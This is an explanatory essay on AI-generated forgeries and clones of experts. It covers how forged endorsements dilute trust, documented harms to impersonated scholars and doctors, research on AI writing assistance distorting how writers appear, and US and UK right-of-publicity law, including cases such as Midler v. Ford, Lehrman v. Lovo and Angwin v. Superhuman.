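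Product recommendations are harder still. Suppose Calder endorses products with the same probabilities as before, 0.9 for one that works and 0.1 for a useless one. Her clone reaches the verdict she would have reached on 80% of products, and its mistakes are equally common for good and bad ones. The probability that it endorses a product is then

- if the product works: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
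- if the product is useless: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.8. The reader who went from 20% to 69% on Calder's own word should reach only 42% on the clone's. An honest, licensed clone that gives her real view four times out of five loses more than half the value of her endorsement, and customers will probably still treat its answer as hers.

Suppose the company that runs the clone takes a commission from the degreaser's maker and adjusts the clone to recommend half of the products it would have rejected. The two probabilities become 0.87 and 0.63, their ratio drops to about 1.4, and the reader's estimate should end at about 26%, barely above the starting point. Calder may have agreed to the clone before the commission existed, but if she gets a share of it, she has a reason not to check the clone's advice too closely.

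She could insist on a contract that limits the clone to repeating verdicts she has already given, but then it couldn't give advice on a new degreaser.

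## Injury to the expert and to trust in experts

A reader who buys a useless degreaser because of the forged essay loses a few pounds. Ruth Calder may lose much more, even though she didn't write the essay or earn anything from it. Other toxicologists could also be harmed if forgeries make people trust toxicologists less. Harm to individual experts is well documented, mostly by famous people describing what happened to them. Harm to experts in general follows from simple arithmetic but has been much harder to find in data.

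### What the expert loses

People who take bad advice may blame the expert whose name was on it. In Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026), John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), warns that patients could sue doctors over counterfeit products or advice the doctors never gave. Axios reports no such lawsuit. The AMA is looking into whether malpractice insurance would help. A doctor who had nothing to do with an advertisement would presumably have a good defence but would still need a lawyer.

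Most of the blame that falls on an imitated expert never reaches a court. In an essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, Julia Angwin, who makes her living from writing, describes seeing "an awkward sentence" that Grammarly had written. A customer who saw such a sentence suggested under her name might decide she was a poor editor and never tell anyone.

A false endorsement also makes the expert look paid. If Calder sits on the panel advising regulators about the degreaser when the essay appears, she will seem to have made up her mind in advance, possibly for money. Disclosing the sponsor but keeping the false byline makes this worse, because a line saying that the trade association paid for the essay suggests that it paid her. Sanjay Gupta, a doctor and CNN journalist, told the network that fake advertisements using his likeness, including one for an Alzheimer's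 "cure", had deceived some of his acquaintances. People who believe such an advertisement will probably assume that he was paid.

Some experts have to disown whole lectures they never gave. John Mearsheimer, a scholar of international relations at the University of Chicago, found fake videos of himself discussing Japan's dispute with China. In another fake video, with a Mandarin voiceover, he appeared to say that American influence in Asia was weakening. In *John Mearsheimer on His Fake AI Problem* (2026), he writes that people who know him well have mistaken some of the fakes for real.

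The economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis has the same problem. In *I'm watching myself on YouTube saying things I would never say*, Varoufakis (2026) writes that supporters send him fake videos of himself and ask whether he really said that, while opponents circulate them as proof of his "idiocy". Because the videos mix things he might have said with things he never would, he has to say that a recording is fake and then explain which of its opinions he holds. Some people have told him that the fakes are more articulate than he is.

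Varoufakis himself was briefly unsure whether a forged video of him was real. After a colleague congratulated him on the talk, he watched a couple of minutes of it, trying to remember when he had recorded it. Then he noticed that the video showed him at his desk in Athens, wearing a blue shirt that had never left his island house. A forged essay has no such visual clue. Calder would know that she had never written about this degreaser, but a forged paragraph about solvents in general might make her wonder whether it came from an old talk.

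Experts also lose control over who profits from their names. Angwin said that Superhuman was "selling an imposter version of my hard-earned expertise". Calder might never endorse products because she thinks doing so makes a toxicologist less useful to regulators. The forger then sells an endorsement she has chosen not to sell, and her reputation suffers.

Getting deepfakes removed takes a great deal of time. Prothom Alo's *US academic John Mearsheimer fights to purge his AI deepfakes* describes how Mearsheimer's office identified 43 YouTube channels that used his likeness. YouTube lets people report a whole channel only if their name or image appears in its title, description or avatar, so the office had to report the videos one at a time, which required a dedicated employee. New channels kept appearing, some under names such as "Jhon Mearsheimer". After months of work, YouTube had closed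 41 of the 43.

There may have been other channels. In February 2026, Maldita.es' *A network of 15 YouTube channels with over 200 deepfakes* (2026) reported more than 200 fakes of Mearsheimer in Spanish. If each video took 15 minutes to find and report, 200 of them would take 50 hours. Varoufakis gave up within days because videos that platforms removed came back on other channels. The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who calls the process "whack-a-mole", has started his own YouTube channel in response.

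Well-known victims have staff, audiences and contacts. Julia Angwin, for example, hired a lawyer who had already brought cases against technology companies based on her reporting. A family doctor usually has none of these resources and may not want anyone to know about the impersonation. Whyte thinks cases go unreported because doctors are embarrassed. No professional body seems to have counted how many of its members have been impersonated. The closest thing to a figure is Whyte's remark that "everyone knows someone" affected.

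Some experts may decide to say less in public. eMarketer, a market-research company, reports that one impersonated nutrition educator worries his online videos have only given scammers material. *New AMA Guidelines Counter AI Deepfakes Impersonating Physicians* (Pierce, 2026), however, reports that Whyte wants doctors to get better at using social media. Every genuine video helps forgers, but if careful experts withdraw, the forgeries will face less competition.

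### Text the expert has approved

Text can misrepresent an expert even when she has read and accepted it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured this with 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers in Britain in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 people each wrote a paragraph on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the person's numerical rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph.

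The researchers told the writers to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and 63% of the time they preferred it to their own paragraph. Readers then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted version made writers seem:

- 4.5 points more extreme in their politics
- 7.8 points more confident
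- 0.8 points less open to changing their minds
- 23.4 points more informative

It also made the odds that readers would put the writer in a higher education bracket 5.3 times as high. All three models distorted impressions in much the same way. The average shift across 20 scales was 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating to work from, and 4.8 points when it was told to rewrite the writer's whole paragraph.

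Writers disliked some of these effects, rating the acceptability of seeming more extreme at 35 out of 100 on average. But warning a new group of writers about the distortions didn't make them edit more or choose the AI's version less often. In a further study, telling the model to preserve the writer's position reduced the added extremeness from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then had the model write several drafts and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the least distorting one. That cut the added extremeness to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI's version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Readers tend to associate confidence, clarity and extremeness with one another, so reducing one reduces the others.

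The distortion can benefit the writer in the short run. In a game with real money, readers had 20p and could send some of it to a paragraph's author, who received three times that amount and decided how much to return. Readers sent 1.56p more to authors who had used AI. AI-assisted paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.41 points more than human ones. Both differences were larger, at 2.49p and 2.87 points, where the AI had changed readers' impressions most.

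These writers were members of the public giving political opinions, not experts, and nobody forged anything. Experts who already sound sure of themselves might notice little difference, since AI added 2.6 points of confidence to writers who were near the top of the scale without it and 18.3 to those near the bottom. A toxicologist who hedges on purpose might be affected most. If Calder let a model polish a cautious paragraph about the degreaser, readers might trust her more but also think she is more certain than she is. She would then take the blame for that certainty if the product turned out to be harmful. Forgery is probably worse, because the agency supplies only a conclusion and Calder never sees the draft.

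### How forgeries dilute genuine endorsements

Forgeries also harm experts whom nobody has impersonated. Suppose, as before, that an expert endorses a product with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.1 if it is useless. Now add a forger who, whenever the expert has not endorsed a product, produces a fake endorsement with probability q. If the product works, the reader sees a real endorsement with probability 0.9 and a fake one with probability 0.1 × q. If the product is useless, those probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 × q. The likelihood ratio of an endorsement is therefore

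(0.9 + 0.1q) / (0.1 + 0.9q)

For a reader who gives the product a 20% chance of working before seeing the endorsement, the effect is:

| q | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

The first forgeries do most of the damage. A forger who fakes one in ten of the missing endorsements (q = 0.1) nearly halves the ratio of the endorsement rate for products that work to the rate for useless ones, because useless products are missing far more endorsements. About 1% of the endorsements for products that work are then fake, compared with 47% of those for useless products.

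The result changes little if sponsors forge endorsements only for useless products, perhaps because the makers of good ones can get real endorsements. The ratio becomes 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9q), which is 4.7 at q = 0.1. At q = 1 it is 0.9, so an endorsement would count slightly against the product.

The formula assumes that readers can't tell forgeries from real endorsements, which is nearly true for cloned voices. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about four times out of five, and recognised only about 60% of the AI-generated voices as artificial. If readers rejected 60% of forgeries and no genuine endorsements, then at q = 0.5 only 0.2 would get through, and the ratio would be 3.3 instead of 1.7. In practice they would probably reject some genuine endorsements too, which would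 reduce that gain.

Readers also need to know q to use the formula, and they almost never do. If q is 0.5 and a reader assumes it is 0, she ends at 69% when she should be at 30%, and the forger has deceived her. If q is 0.01 and she assumes 0.5, she ends at 30% when she should be at 67%. The injury to trust is this second mistake, in which nobody has lied to her but she has disregarded most of what a real expert told her.

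The actual chance that an expert's apparent statement is fake depends heavily on where it appears. A television doctor's face in a Facebook advertisement for a supplement may well be fake, while a toxicologist's article in a journal that checks its authors probably isn't. Readers who make this distinction can ignore the advertisement and still give the article its full weight. Those who don't will suspect every expert, including ones no forger has copied. The forger profits, while the suspicion harms experts and everyone who relies on them.

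At q = 1 the name is worthless, and the reader has only the argument to go on. Varoufakis finds some hope in this. He writes that the ancient Athenians had a principle called *isegoria*, which he interprets as the right to have your views judged on their merits, whoever you are. If nobody can verify who is speaking in a video, people might have to judge what is said. He doesn't think this is enough, because the platforms would still decide whose speech to mark as authentic. *Isegoria* also suits politics better than toxicology, where readers need the expert's judgement.

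### Real statements dismissed as fake

Once people know that forgeries exist, anyone can claim a genuine statement is forged. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend". Calder could sign an essay for the association, regret it when a journalist asks about the fee, and say a machine wrote it. If she published a real warning about the degreaser, the association could tell customers it was a deepfake.

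The best evidence concerns politicians. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned about real scandals involving politicians. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story fake news or a deepfake. Some of these responses stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and others urged supporters to rally against the politician's opponents. Both kinds raised support for the politician more than apologising or staying silent did, and at least as much as a simple denial.

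A politician's lie that a real scandal was fake worked mainly when people had read about the scandal. It largely failed when they had seen a video, although in one experiment rallying supporters also helped to discredit the footage. This is bad for experts, whose statements are mostly text. In another experiment, a fact-check could wipe out the politician's gain. But an expert's readers don't have the same loyalties as a politician's supporters. Nobody seems to have tested whether an expert can escape an embarrassing statement by calling it fake, or whether a company can discredit a genuine warning the same way.

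False denials also make true ones less believable. Suppose a reader thinks the essay is equally likely to be Calder's own or a forgery, and Calder denies writing it. She would always deny a forgery. If experts denied only one in ten of their genuine essays, her denial would multiply the odds of forgery by 1 / 0.1 = 10, and the reader would be 91% sure that she was telling the truth. If experts falsely denied half of their embarrassing essays, the odds would only double, and the reader would be 67% sure. These rates are invented, but whatever the real ones are, a denial is less convincing when false denials are more common. Vered Horesh of the AI company Bria, quoted by Prothom Alo, describes the result as the burden of proof shifting to the victim.

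### Whether trust has fallen

Many people expect forgeries to damage trust in experts. When the AMA proposed new protections for doctors in April 2026, it said impersonation scams erode the relationship between patients and physicians. Think Global Health, an online publication, says patients who encounter fake doctors start to doubt genuine telehealth messages. Neither offers a measurement of this effect. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the research, says only that trust in the health system "may" suffer. The literature review in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* describes abundant speculation about the harms of deepfakes.

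Doctors report a loss of trust. The Physicians Foundation's *The Effect of Misinformation and Disinformation on Physicians' Ability to Provide Quality Care* reports a survey of more than 1,000 American physicians, which ran in March 2026 according to Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Docs are seeing more patients influenced by mis- and disinformation*. In the survey, 34% said that misinformation often or very often led to a breakdown of trust with patients, and 45% said that it often or very often led patients to refuse recommended care. The share who saw patients influenced by misinformation at least a moderate amount of the time rose from 61% in 2025 to 69%.

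The survey is weak evidence about forged experts because the foundation asked doctors about any kind of misinformation they had noticed and didn't ask patients whom they trusted. A patient who refuses a vaccine because of a rumour counts as much as one who has seen a deepfake. The physicians mostly blamed social media, and TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026) concludes that AI isn't behind the increase. That conclusion goes too far, because it rests on how few physicians blamed patients' use of chatbots, and a fake video of a doctor on TikTok would count as social media.

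Polls of public trust in doctors and scientists in general wouldn't settle the question either. Political arguments, drug prices and bad experiences in hospital can all affect the results, so a fall in trust would not show that forgeries had caused it.

Experiments come closer, and so far they are fairly reassuring. Schiff and colleagues expected politicians' false claims of fakery to reduce trust in the media, but generally found no such effect. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) reports what happened when people were taught how misinformation persuades. The researchers classified 214,646 fact-checked claims and found that about 65% used some appeal to authority. They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups. One group received no briefing. Another learned about the common tactics, practised spotting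 them, and read a reminder that a persuasive tactic doesn't make a claim false. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were, from 1 to 7.

Average belief in the true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. Belief in the false claims was 0.23 points lower with the full briefing than with none. The briefing didn't significantly improve people's overall ability to tell true claims from false ones, though it seemed to help with unfamiliar subjects. Learning that misinformation often borrows authority therefore need not make people cynical about accurate information, at least in the short term. But the researchers could rule out only a drop in belief in true claims of more than 0.3 standard deviations. They also tested a careful lesson, and people who learn about forgeries by falling for one may react differently.

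The reminder may matter too. When the researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the list of tactics without the reminder, its ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its ratings of false claims did not fall. People who received only the list did not rate true claims lower, but the researchers cite earlier work in which fact-checks and media-literacy tips made people more sceptical of accurate information as well.

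If forged endorsements became common and people went on trusting experts as before, they would be overconfident, like the reader who ends at 69% when the evidence supports only 30%. Polls would show the same steady trust if there were hardly any forgeries. To tell the two cases apart, someone would also have to estimate q by taking a sample of endorsements and asking the experts which ones they had made.

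## Law on the use of a person's name, voice and likeness

If Ruth Calder finds the forged essay, she will want someone to take it down and pay for the harm. In the United States, her most obvious claim is under the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or identity. This right is a matter of state law and varies by state. Courts and legislatures developed it for cases such as portraits on packaging and singers in commercials, so it applies fairly well to a forged byline but poorly to imitated prose.

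### New York and California

In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters without asking her. The decision was unpopular, and the next year the legislature passed what are now sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law. Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a federal ruling on cloned voices, lists what someone suing under section 51 has to show:

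- the defendant used the person's name, portrait, picture or voice
- within New York
- for advertising or trade
- without written consent

Advertising means soliciting customers for a particular product or service. Trade covers uses that would draw business to the firm. The person whose identity was used doesn't have to prove that anyone was fooled.

California has two versions of the right. Section 3344 of its Civil Code, which dates from 1971, prohibits knowingly using someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell them, without prior consent. The minimum award is $750, and a successful plaintiff can also claim the profits from the use. The second version is common law, which judges develop case by case. In her complaint against Grammarly's owner, Angwin lists its elements as use of the person's identity, appropriation of their name or likeness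 to the defendant's advantage, lack of consent, and injury. "Identity" is broader than any term in the two statutes, and much of the later argument has been about what it covers.

### Three versions of the degreaser essay

Suppose the essay appears in three versions. One carries Calder's byline. Another runs under the health website's name with the line "inspired by the work of Ruth Calder". The last has no name, but anyone who knew her prose would recognise the style.

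The association used Calder's name in the byline without her consent, so the dispute would be about whether the essay is advertising. New York's statute does not cover newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, which include the safety of a solvent that regulators are reviewing. Calder could reply that the essay is an advertisement in disguise, an exception that New York courts recognise, because manufacturers paid for it and it recommends their product. She could also cite the case of the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn, who in the 1960s won a court order against a biography full of invented dialogue. An entirely invented essay is a clearer case of fiction presented as fact.

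Her New York claim is therefore stronger if the essay names a brand and links to a shop than if it only urges regulators to leave the solvent alone. California's common law may suit the second kind of essay better, since it covers using her identity to the association's advantage even if the association sold nothing. Free-speech defences would still apply.

Calder also has only one year to sue in New York. The year runs from first publication, not from the day she finds out, so the deadline could pass before she learns of the essay. Oetken declined to dismiss the voice actors' claims as too late, partly because the software kept producing new recordings. Calder could make the same argument about an unauthorised clone that writes new answers every day, but not about a single essay that nobody has republished.

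The "inspired by" version still uses her name. It may mislead nobody, but that is no defence in itself, because the right of publicity doesn't depend on deception. The purpose of the use is what matters. An article can acknowledge a scientist whose work it discusses without asking her, but the same line in large type above a picture of the degreaser uses her name to sell the product.

She has almost no claim in New York over the unsigned version. Courts there have consistently dismissed section 51 claims over characters with made-up names, even when people could identify the real person. The same reasoning weakens her claim if the association writes about "the toxicologist who led the state's solvent survey" without naming her.

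In California, Calder could cite *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had run an advertisement showing a robot in a wig and gown beside a game-show board, and viewers recognised the television presenter Vanna White. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the robot was not White's "likeness" under section 3344 but allowed her common-law claim because Samsung had evoked her identity. The phrase about the solvent survey evokes Calder's identity, at least among toxicologists. It is much more doubtful that her sentence rhythms alone could do so.

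### False endorsement under trademark law

The Lanham Act, the main US trademark statute, also gives experts a federal claim. Section 43(a) prohibits using a name, symbol or device in commerce in a way likely to confuse people about who is connected with a product or approves of it. Oetken explains that in the federal courts covering New York, the person must show that confusion is likely and that the defendant used something that works like a trademark, meaning that it identifies a product's source to buyers.

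Judges have let people protect their image or persona on this basis. Woody Allen, for example, sued over advertisements that used a lookalike. A plaintiff doesn't have to be a celebrity, but consumers must know enough about her to infer an endorsement.

This is a problem for Calder, since most readers of a health website have never heard of her. They trust the byline because it belongs to a university toxicologist, and an invented name with the same title might have worked as well. She would argue that the agency chose a real name so that anyone who searched for it would find a real toxicologist, and that regulators and journalists do know her. Her best evidence would be a survey asking readers whether they thought she had approved the essay.

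The closest precedent for "inspired by" is a dispute over the use of the name of the novelist Stephen King, later one of Grammarly's "experts". In 1992 a film company released *The Lawnmower Man* as "Stephen King's", although he had no part in making it and most of the plot was not his. The federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against that billing, but it allowed the credit "based upon" his short story, despite his objection, because the film did use the story's main scene. By the same logic, "inspired by Ruth Calder's solvent survey" would be defensible if the essay drew on the survey, and misleading if the model had merely added her name to generic advice.

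The unsigned version has nothing for a buyer to misread, because a reader who never thinks of Calder cannot be confused about whether she approved it.

### How singers won protection for their voices

In the mid-1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, but her agent refused. The agency had licensed the song, so it hired one of Midler's former backing singers, Ula Hedwig, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The commercial used neither Midler's name nor her picture. Copyright law did not help Midler, because it lets anyone imitate a recording as long as they don't copy it.

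In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit let Bette Midler sue over a commercial in which another singer, Ula Hedwig, imitated her. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code did not cover the imitation, because the judges read "voice" there as the person's own voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But they held that under California's common law, a company that deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product takes something that isn't its own. They called the voice "more personal than any work of authorship". A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

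Tom Waits won a larger sum from the snack company Frito-Lay. Waits had said publicly that musicians should not make commercials. For a Doritos radio advertisement, the company's agency hired a singer who had performed Waits's songs for years and could copy his gravelly voice. The jury awarded Waits $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld both awards in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). The court also accepted that Waits could sue for false endorsement, but struck out the damages on that claim because they compensated him twice for the same harm.

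The defendants admitted copying Waits's style but denied imitating his voice, and asked the trial judge to explain the difference to the jury in detail. The judge refused and told jurors only to decide whether Waits's voice was distinctive and widely known, and whether the defendants had deliberately imitated it. The Ninth Circuit approved. The defendants and the judge both took for granted that the law protects a voice but not a style, a distinction that matters for imitations in text.

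### Lehrman v. Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York. In 2019 and 2020, strangers on the freelance website Fiverr paid Sage $400 and Lehrman $1,200 for recordings. According to their complaint, the buyers promised to use Sage's recordings only as test scripts for radio advertisements and Lehrman's only for research. The complaint also says that both buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells computer-generated narration. In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast whose artificial narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. They then found that Lovo was selling clones of both voices to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

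In July 2025 Oetken, a federal judge in Manhattan, decided which claims could go ahead, assuming the actors' account was true. He dismissed most of the federal claims. The false-endorsement claim failed because clients pay voice actors for the sound itself, so their voices are mainly a service rather than a sign of who supplied it. The claim would have failed even if the actors had been famous. Oetken cited an earlier case in which Babe Ruth's daughters could not stop a publisher from putting his photographs in a baseball calendar, because the photographs were part of the calendar's content and did not indicate who made or endorsed it.

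The judge also worried that a trademark in a voice could let Lehrman sue a new actor who happened to sound like him, because the Lanham Act doesn't require intent. The false-advertising claim failed partly because Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones.

Most of the copyright claims also failed. Copyright law expressly allows new recordings that imitate the sounds of old ones. Oetken dismissed the claim over training because the actors had not explained in their complaint what training a model involves, but he let them try again. Sage kept one copyright claim because Lovo had played part of her actual recording in presentations to investors.

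The New York publicity claims went ahead. Lovo argued that because the legislature had added "digital replicas" of dead performers to the law in 2021, it must have meant to leave out replicas of the living. Judge Oetken disagreed, because New York's highest court had already decided that a computer-made image of a living person could count as a portrait, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "picture". He also rejected the idea that selling the clones under invented names protected Lovo, since that would open a huge loophole. The contract claims went ahead too, along with a consumer-protection claim over Lovo's promise that customers could use the voices commercially.

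This ruling protects a person whose entire voice has been copied, even if the copy does not identify them. Oetken distinguished that from copying single attributes such as tone or pitch, and a writer's habit of opening with the dose seems closer to an attribute.

### Greene v. Google

David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, says friends and colleagues recognised him in the default male voice of Google's NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. He sued in a California court in January 2026 (*Greene v. Google*), with claims under section 3344, the common-law right and unfair-competition law, and for unjust enrichment. He alleges that Google imitated his delivery, cadence and persona as well as his sound. Google denies this and says the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM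 Cloned His Voice*.

The report also mentions a forensic analysis that gave 53–60% confidence that the voice was trained on Greene's recordings. If that is a probability and the analyst started from even odds, the likelihood ratio is between

0.53 / 0.47 ≈ 1.1 and 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

which is very little. Greene would need better evidence, perhaps from Google's own records. If Google did hire an actor, he could still win under *Midler* by showing that the company picked or directed the actor to sound like him, but an accidental resemblance would not be enough.

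Google moved the case to federal court and argued that the Copyright Act overrides Greene's state claims because his real complaint was that Google had copied his broadcasts. Judge Charles Breyer rejected this argument in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (2026) and sent the case back to state court. He reasoned that Greene's claims concern the product's output, a voice like Greene's, and not its inputs, and that a voice, unlike a single performance, can't be fixed in a recording. Google also argued that *Midler* involved a human mimic, but Breyer replied that *Midler* was about imitation in general.

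*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reported on 29 October 2026 that a California judge had overruled Google's demurrer, which argued that the lawsuit had no legal basis even if every fact alleged in it was true. Greene has not won the case, but he can now try to prove his allegations. The section 3344 claim may depend on whether training a model on someone's recordings counts as using their own voice, a question that did not arise in *Midler*. *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that in August the two companies asked federal judges to dismiss claims by book narrators and others in similar disputes.

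### Does a prose style count as a voice?

The argument for extending *Midler* to prose has some merit, since people also say that a writer has a voice. An agency that asked Calder for an essay, was refused, and then had a model write one just like hers would have behaved much as Ford's agency did. Cheap fine-tuning can now reproduce a novelist's style well enough to persuade trained readers. Under *White*, a company can also take someone's identity without using their name, face or voice.

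A claim by Calder under *Midler* would face serious obstacles. The case protects only a distinctive and widely known voice that someone has deliberately imitated, and prose rarely identifies its author as reliably as a voice does. Even specialists in Daniel Dennett's work picked his answers out of five only about half the time, and far fewer people know Calder's style than Dennett's. A jury would have to believe that readers recognised her from the writing alone.

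A writing style is also easier to share than a voice. Calder's doctoral students may well open with the dose because she taught them to. Oetken's worry about people who innocently sound like someone else applies more strongly to prose, since nearly every writer has learnt by copying someone.

The last obstacle is federal copyright law, which bars states from creating rights equivalent to copyright in the kinds of work it covers. Copyright does not protect style, but the bar extends to elements of those works that copyright leaves free for everyone, as Breyer's order explains. Greene avoided the bar because a voice belongs to a person and exists apart from any recording. Calder's style exists mainly in her copyrighted articles, so the association could argue that a state-law right in her style is a copyright claim. She would answer that she is protecting her identity, not her sentences. That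 answer is convincing if the essay also points to her by something other than style, but much weaker otherwise.

An unsigned imitation would probably be lawful under all these rules, even if a sponsor paid for it. It would also harm Calder less, since her reputation suffers only if readers connect the essay with her.

### Angwin v. Superhuman

Julia Angwin's case avoids the problem of style because Grammarly used her name. She filed it in federal court in Manhattan on 11 March 2026, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review had used without consent, with a subclass of New York residents. She is suing under New York's statute, California's right of publicity and unjust enrichment, but not under the Lanham Act.

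Angwin's suit against Grammarly leaves out the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which makes sense. Grammarly had notices denying any affiliation, and a trademark claim would have led to a dispute over whether customers noticed them. The publicity claims do not require confusion, so a disclaimer does not defeat them. Angwin does argue that customers would blame her for bad advice, for instance after a poor mark at school, but that argument concerns her injury.

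Her difficulty is more likely to be showing that the names were used for trade. The use looks like ordinary commentary if a court accepts Superhuman's defence that it was crediting its sources, but like trade if the court sees the names as a feature that customers paid for. The complaint notes that the advice was new, which helps her because it means the names were attached to judgements rather than quotations.

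Money is the other difficulty. Federal courts hear class actions of this kind only if more than $5 million is at stake. If the class has 500 members, that works out at

$5,000,000 / 500 = $10,000 each

or more than 13 times the $750 minimum in California's statute. Angwin would have to show substantial profits from the names, or a high price for a licence, and Superhuman's chief executive has already said that hardly anyone used the feature. The complaint argues that individual awards may be too small to justify separate lawsuits, which is the usual reason for a class action.

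New York's section 50 covers only living people, so it would not help the heirs of Carl Sagan or bell hooks, whose names the feature also used. California has a separate statute that protects people for 70 years after their death.

### News, parody and passing mentions

The law allows many uses of a person's name without consent, because a right to control every use would let experts block criticism. Section 3344 exempts news, public affairs, sports broadcasts and political campaigns. A journalist can quote Calder, describe her opinions and call them wrong, even in a for-profit newspaper. Courts also excuse incidental uses, such as a single mention of her in a long book about solvents, because the name does not help sell the book.

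Fiction gets wide protection too. In 2018 a California appeals court threw out a claim by the actress Olivia de Havilland over a television drama that showed her giving an interview she never gave. The judges held that film-makers do not need permission to portray real people. By the same reasoning, a novelist can presumably invent a lecture by Calder. The degreaser essay is different because it is presented as true and used to sell something.

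For works that fall between these examples, California's courts ask whether the defendant has transformed the person's likeness into something new or merely reproduced it. In 2001 they ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with a realistic drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act. Two years later they protected a comic book that had turned two real musicians into half-human worms. Expert clones fare badly under this test, because the more faithfully a clone reproduces Calder, the less it transforms her likeness. A parody in which she recommends degreaser as salad dressing would have a much stronger defense.

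### Immunity for platforms

Even a strong claim may fail against the website that published the essay. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online services from liability for material that someone else provided. It makes an exception for intellectual property law, but courts disagree about whether that includes the right of publicity.

*Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre* (2023) came from the same federal district as Angwin's case. Patty Ratermann, a model, had licensed her image for limited use on Instagram, then found it in skincare advertising on the websites of Amazon, Walgreens and Ulta. The judge dismissed her New York claims against the retailers, reasoning that Sections 50 and 51 protect privacy and so do not fall under the exception for intellectual property law.

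A federal appeals court in Philadelphia had gone the other way in 2021. The newsreader Karen Hepp had sued Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph, and the judges treated Pennsylvania's right of publicity as intellectual property, which section 230 exempts. The Ninth Circuit takes a third position, that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law. Whether Calder can sue a health website over an essay that an agency submitted therefore depends partly on which state's law applies and which court hears the case. Her false-endorsement claim is a form of federal trademark claim, so section 230 probably doesn't bar it, but it is harder to win.

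The immunity does not protect the agency or the association, which created the essay. It should also do little to protect a company whose own software writes the advice and attaches the name, as Grammarly's did. It helps most when a platform hosts someone else's forgery, as TikTok did with the videos of David Taylor-Robinson. In such cases the forger is often impossible to find.

### Digital replica laws

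Several legislatures have responded to cloned voices and faces with laws on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made versions of a real person's voice or likeness. These laws fill some of the gaps in protection for performers but do almost nothing about text that imitates a person.

| Law or proposal | Whom it protects | What counts as a replica or voice |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2021 | Dead performers | A realistic new performance in sound or video |
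| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, 2024 | Anyone | Sound identifiable as the person's, real or simulated |
| California, 2024 | Dead personalities | A realistic voice or visual likeness in a recording, image or video |
| Illinois, 2024 | Anyone | A voice, image or likeness in sound or video |
| NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress, 2025 version | Anyone | A highly realistic voice or visual likeness |
| Denmark's proposal, 2025 | Anyone | Realistic imitations of features such as face and voice |

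An essay is not a digital replica under any of these definitions, however closely it imitates Calder, because it contains no sound or picture. Most of the definitions would cover an audio version of the same essay in her cloned voice. Tennessee's law also protects names, as older publicity statutes do, but that adds little to what Calder could already claim. California passed a companion law in 2024, which also concerns recordings and performances. It makes contract terms allowing replicas of living performers unenforceable, but only if the terms are too vague about how the replica will be used and the performer had no lawyer or union.

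The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act would class its new right as intellectual property for the purposes of section 230, which would remove the obstacle Ratermann faced. It would also protect platforms that act on complaints. Denmark's proposal would use copyright law to protect people against imitation until 50 years after their death, with exceptions for parody and satire.

Britain has no general right of publicity. Celebrities have relied instead on passing off, a claim against traders who mislead customers about who is behind a product. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won damages in 2002 from a radio station that had doctored a photograph to show him listening to the station. In December 2024 the government began consulting on copyright and AI, including whether the law gives people enough protection against digital replicas.

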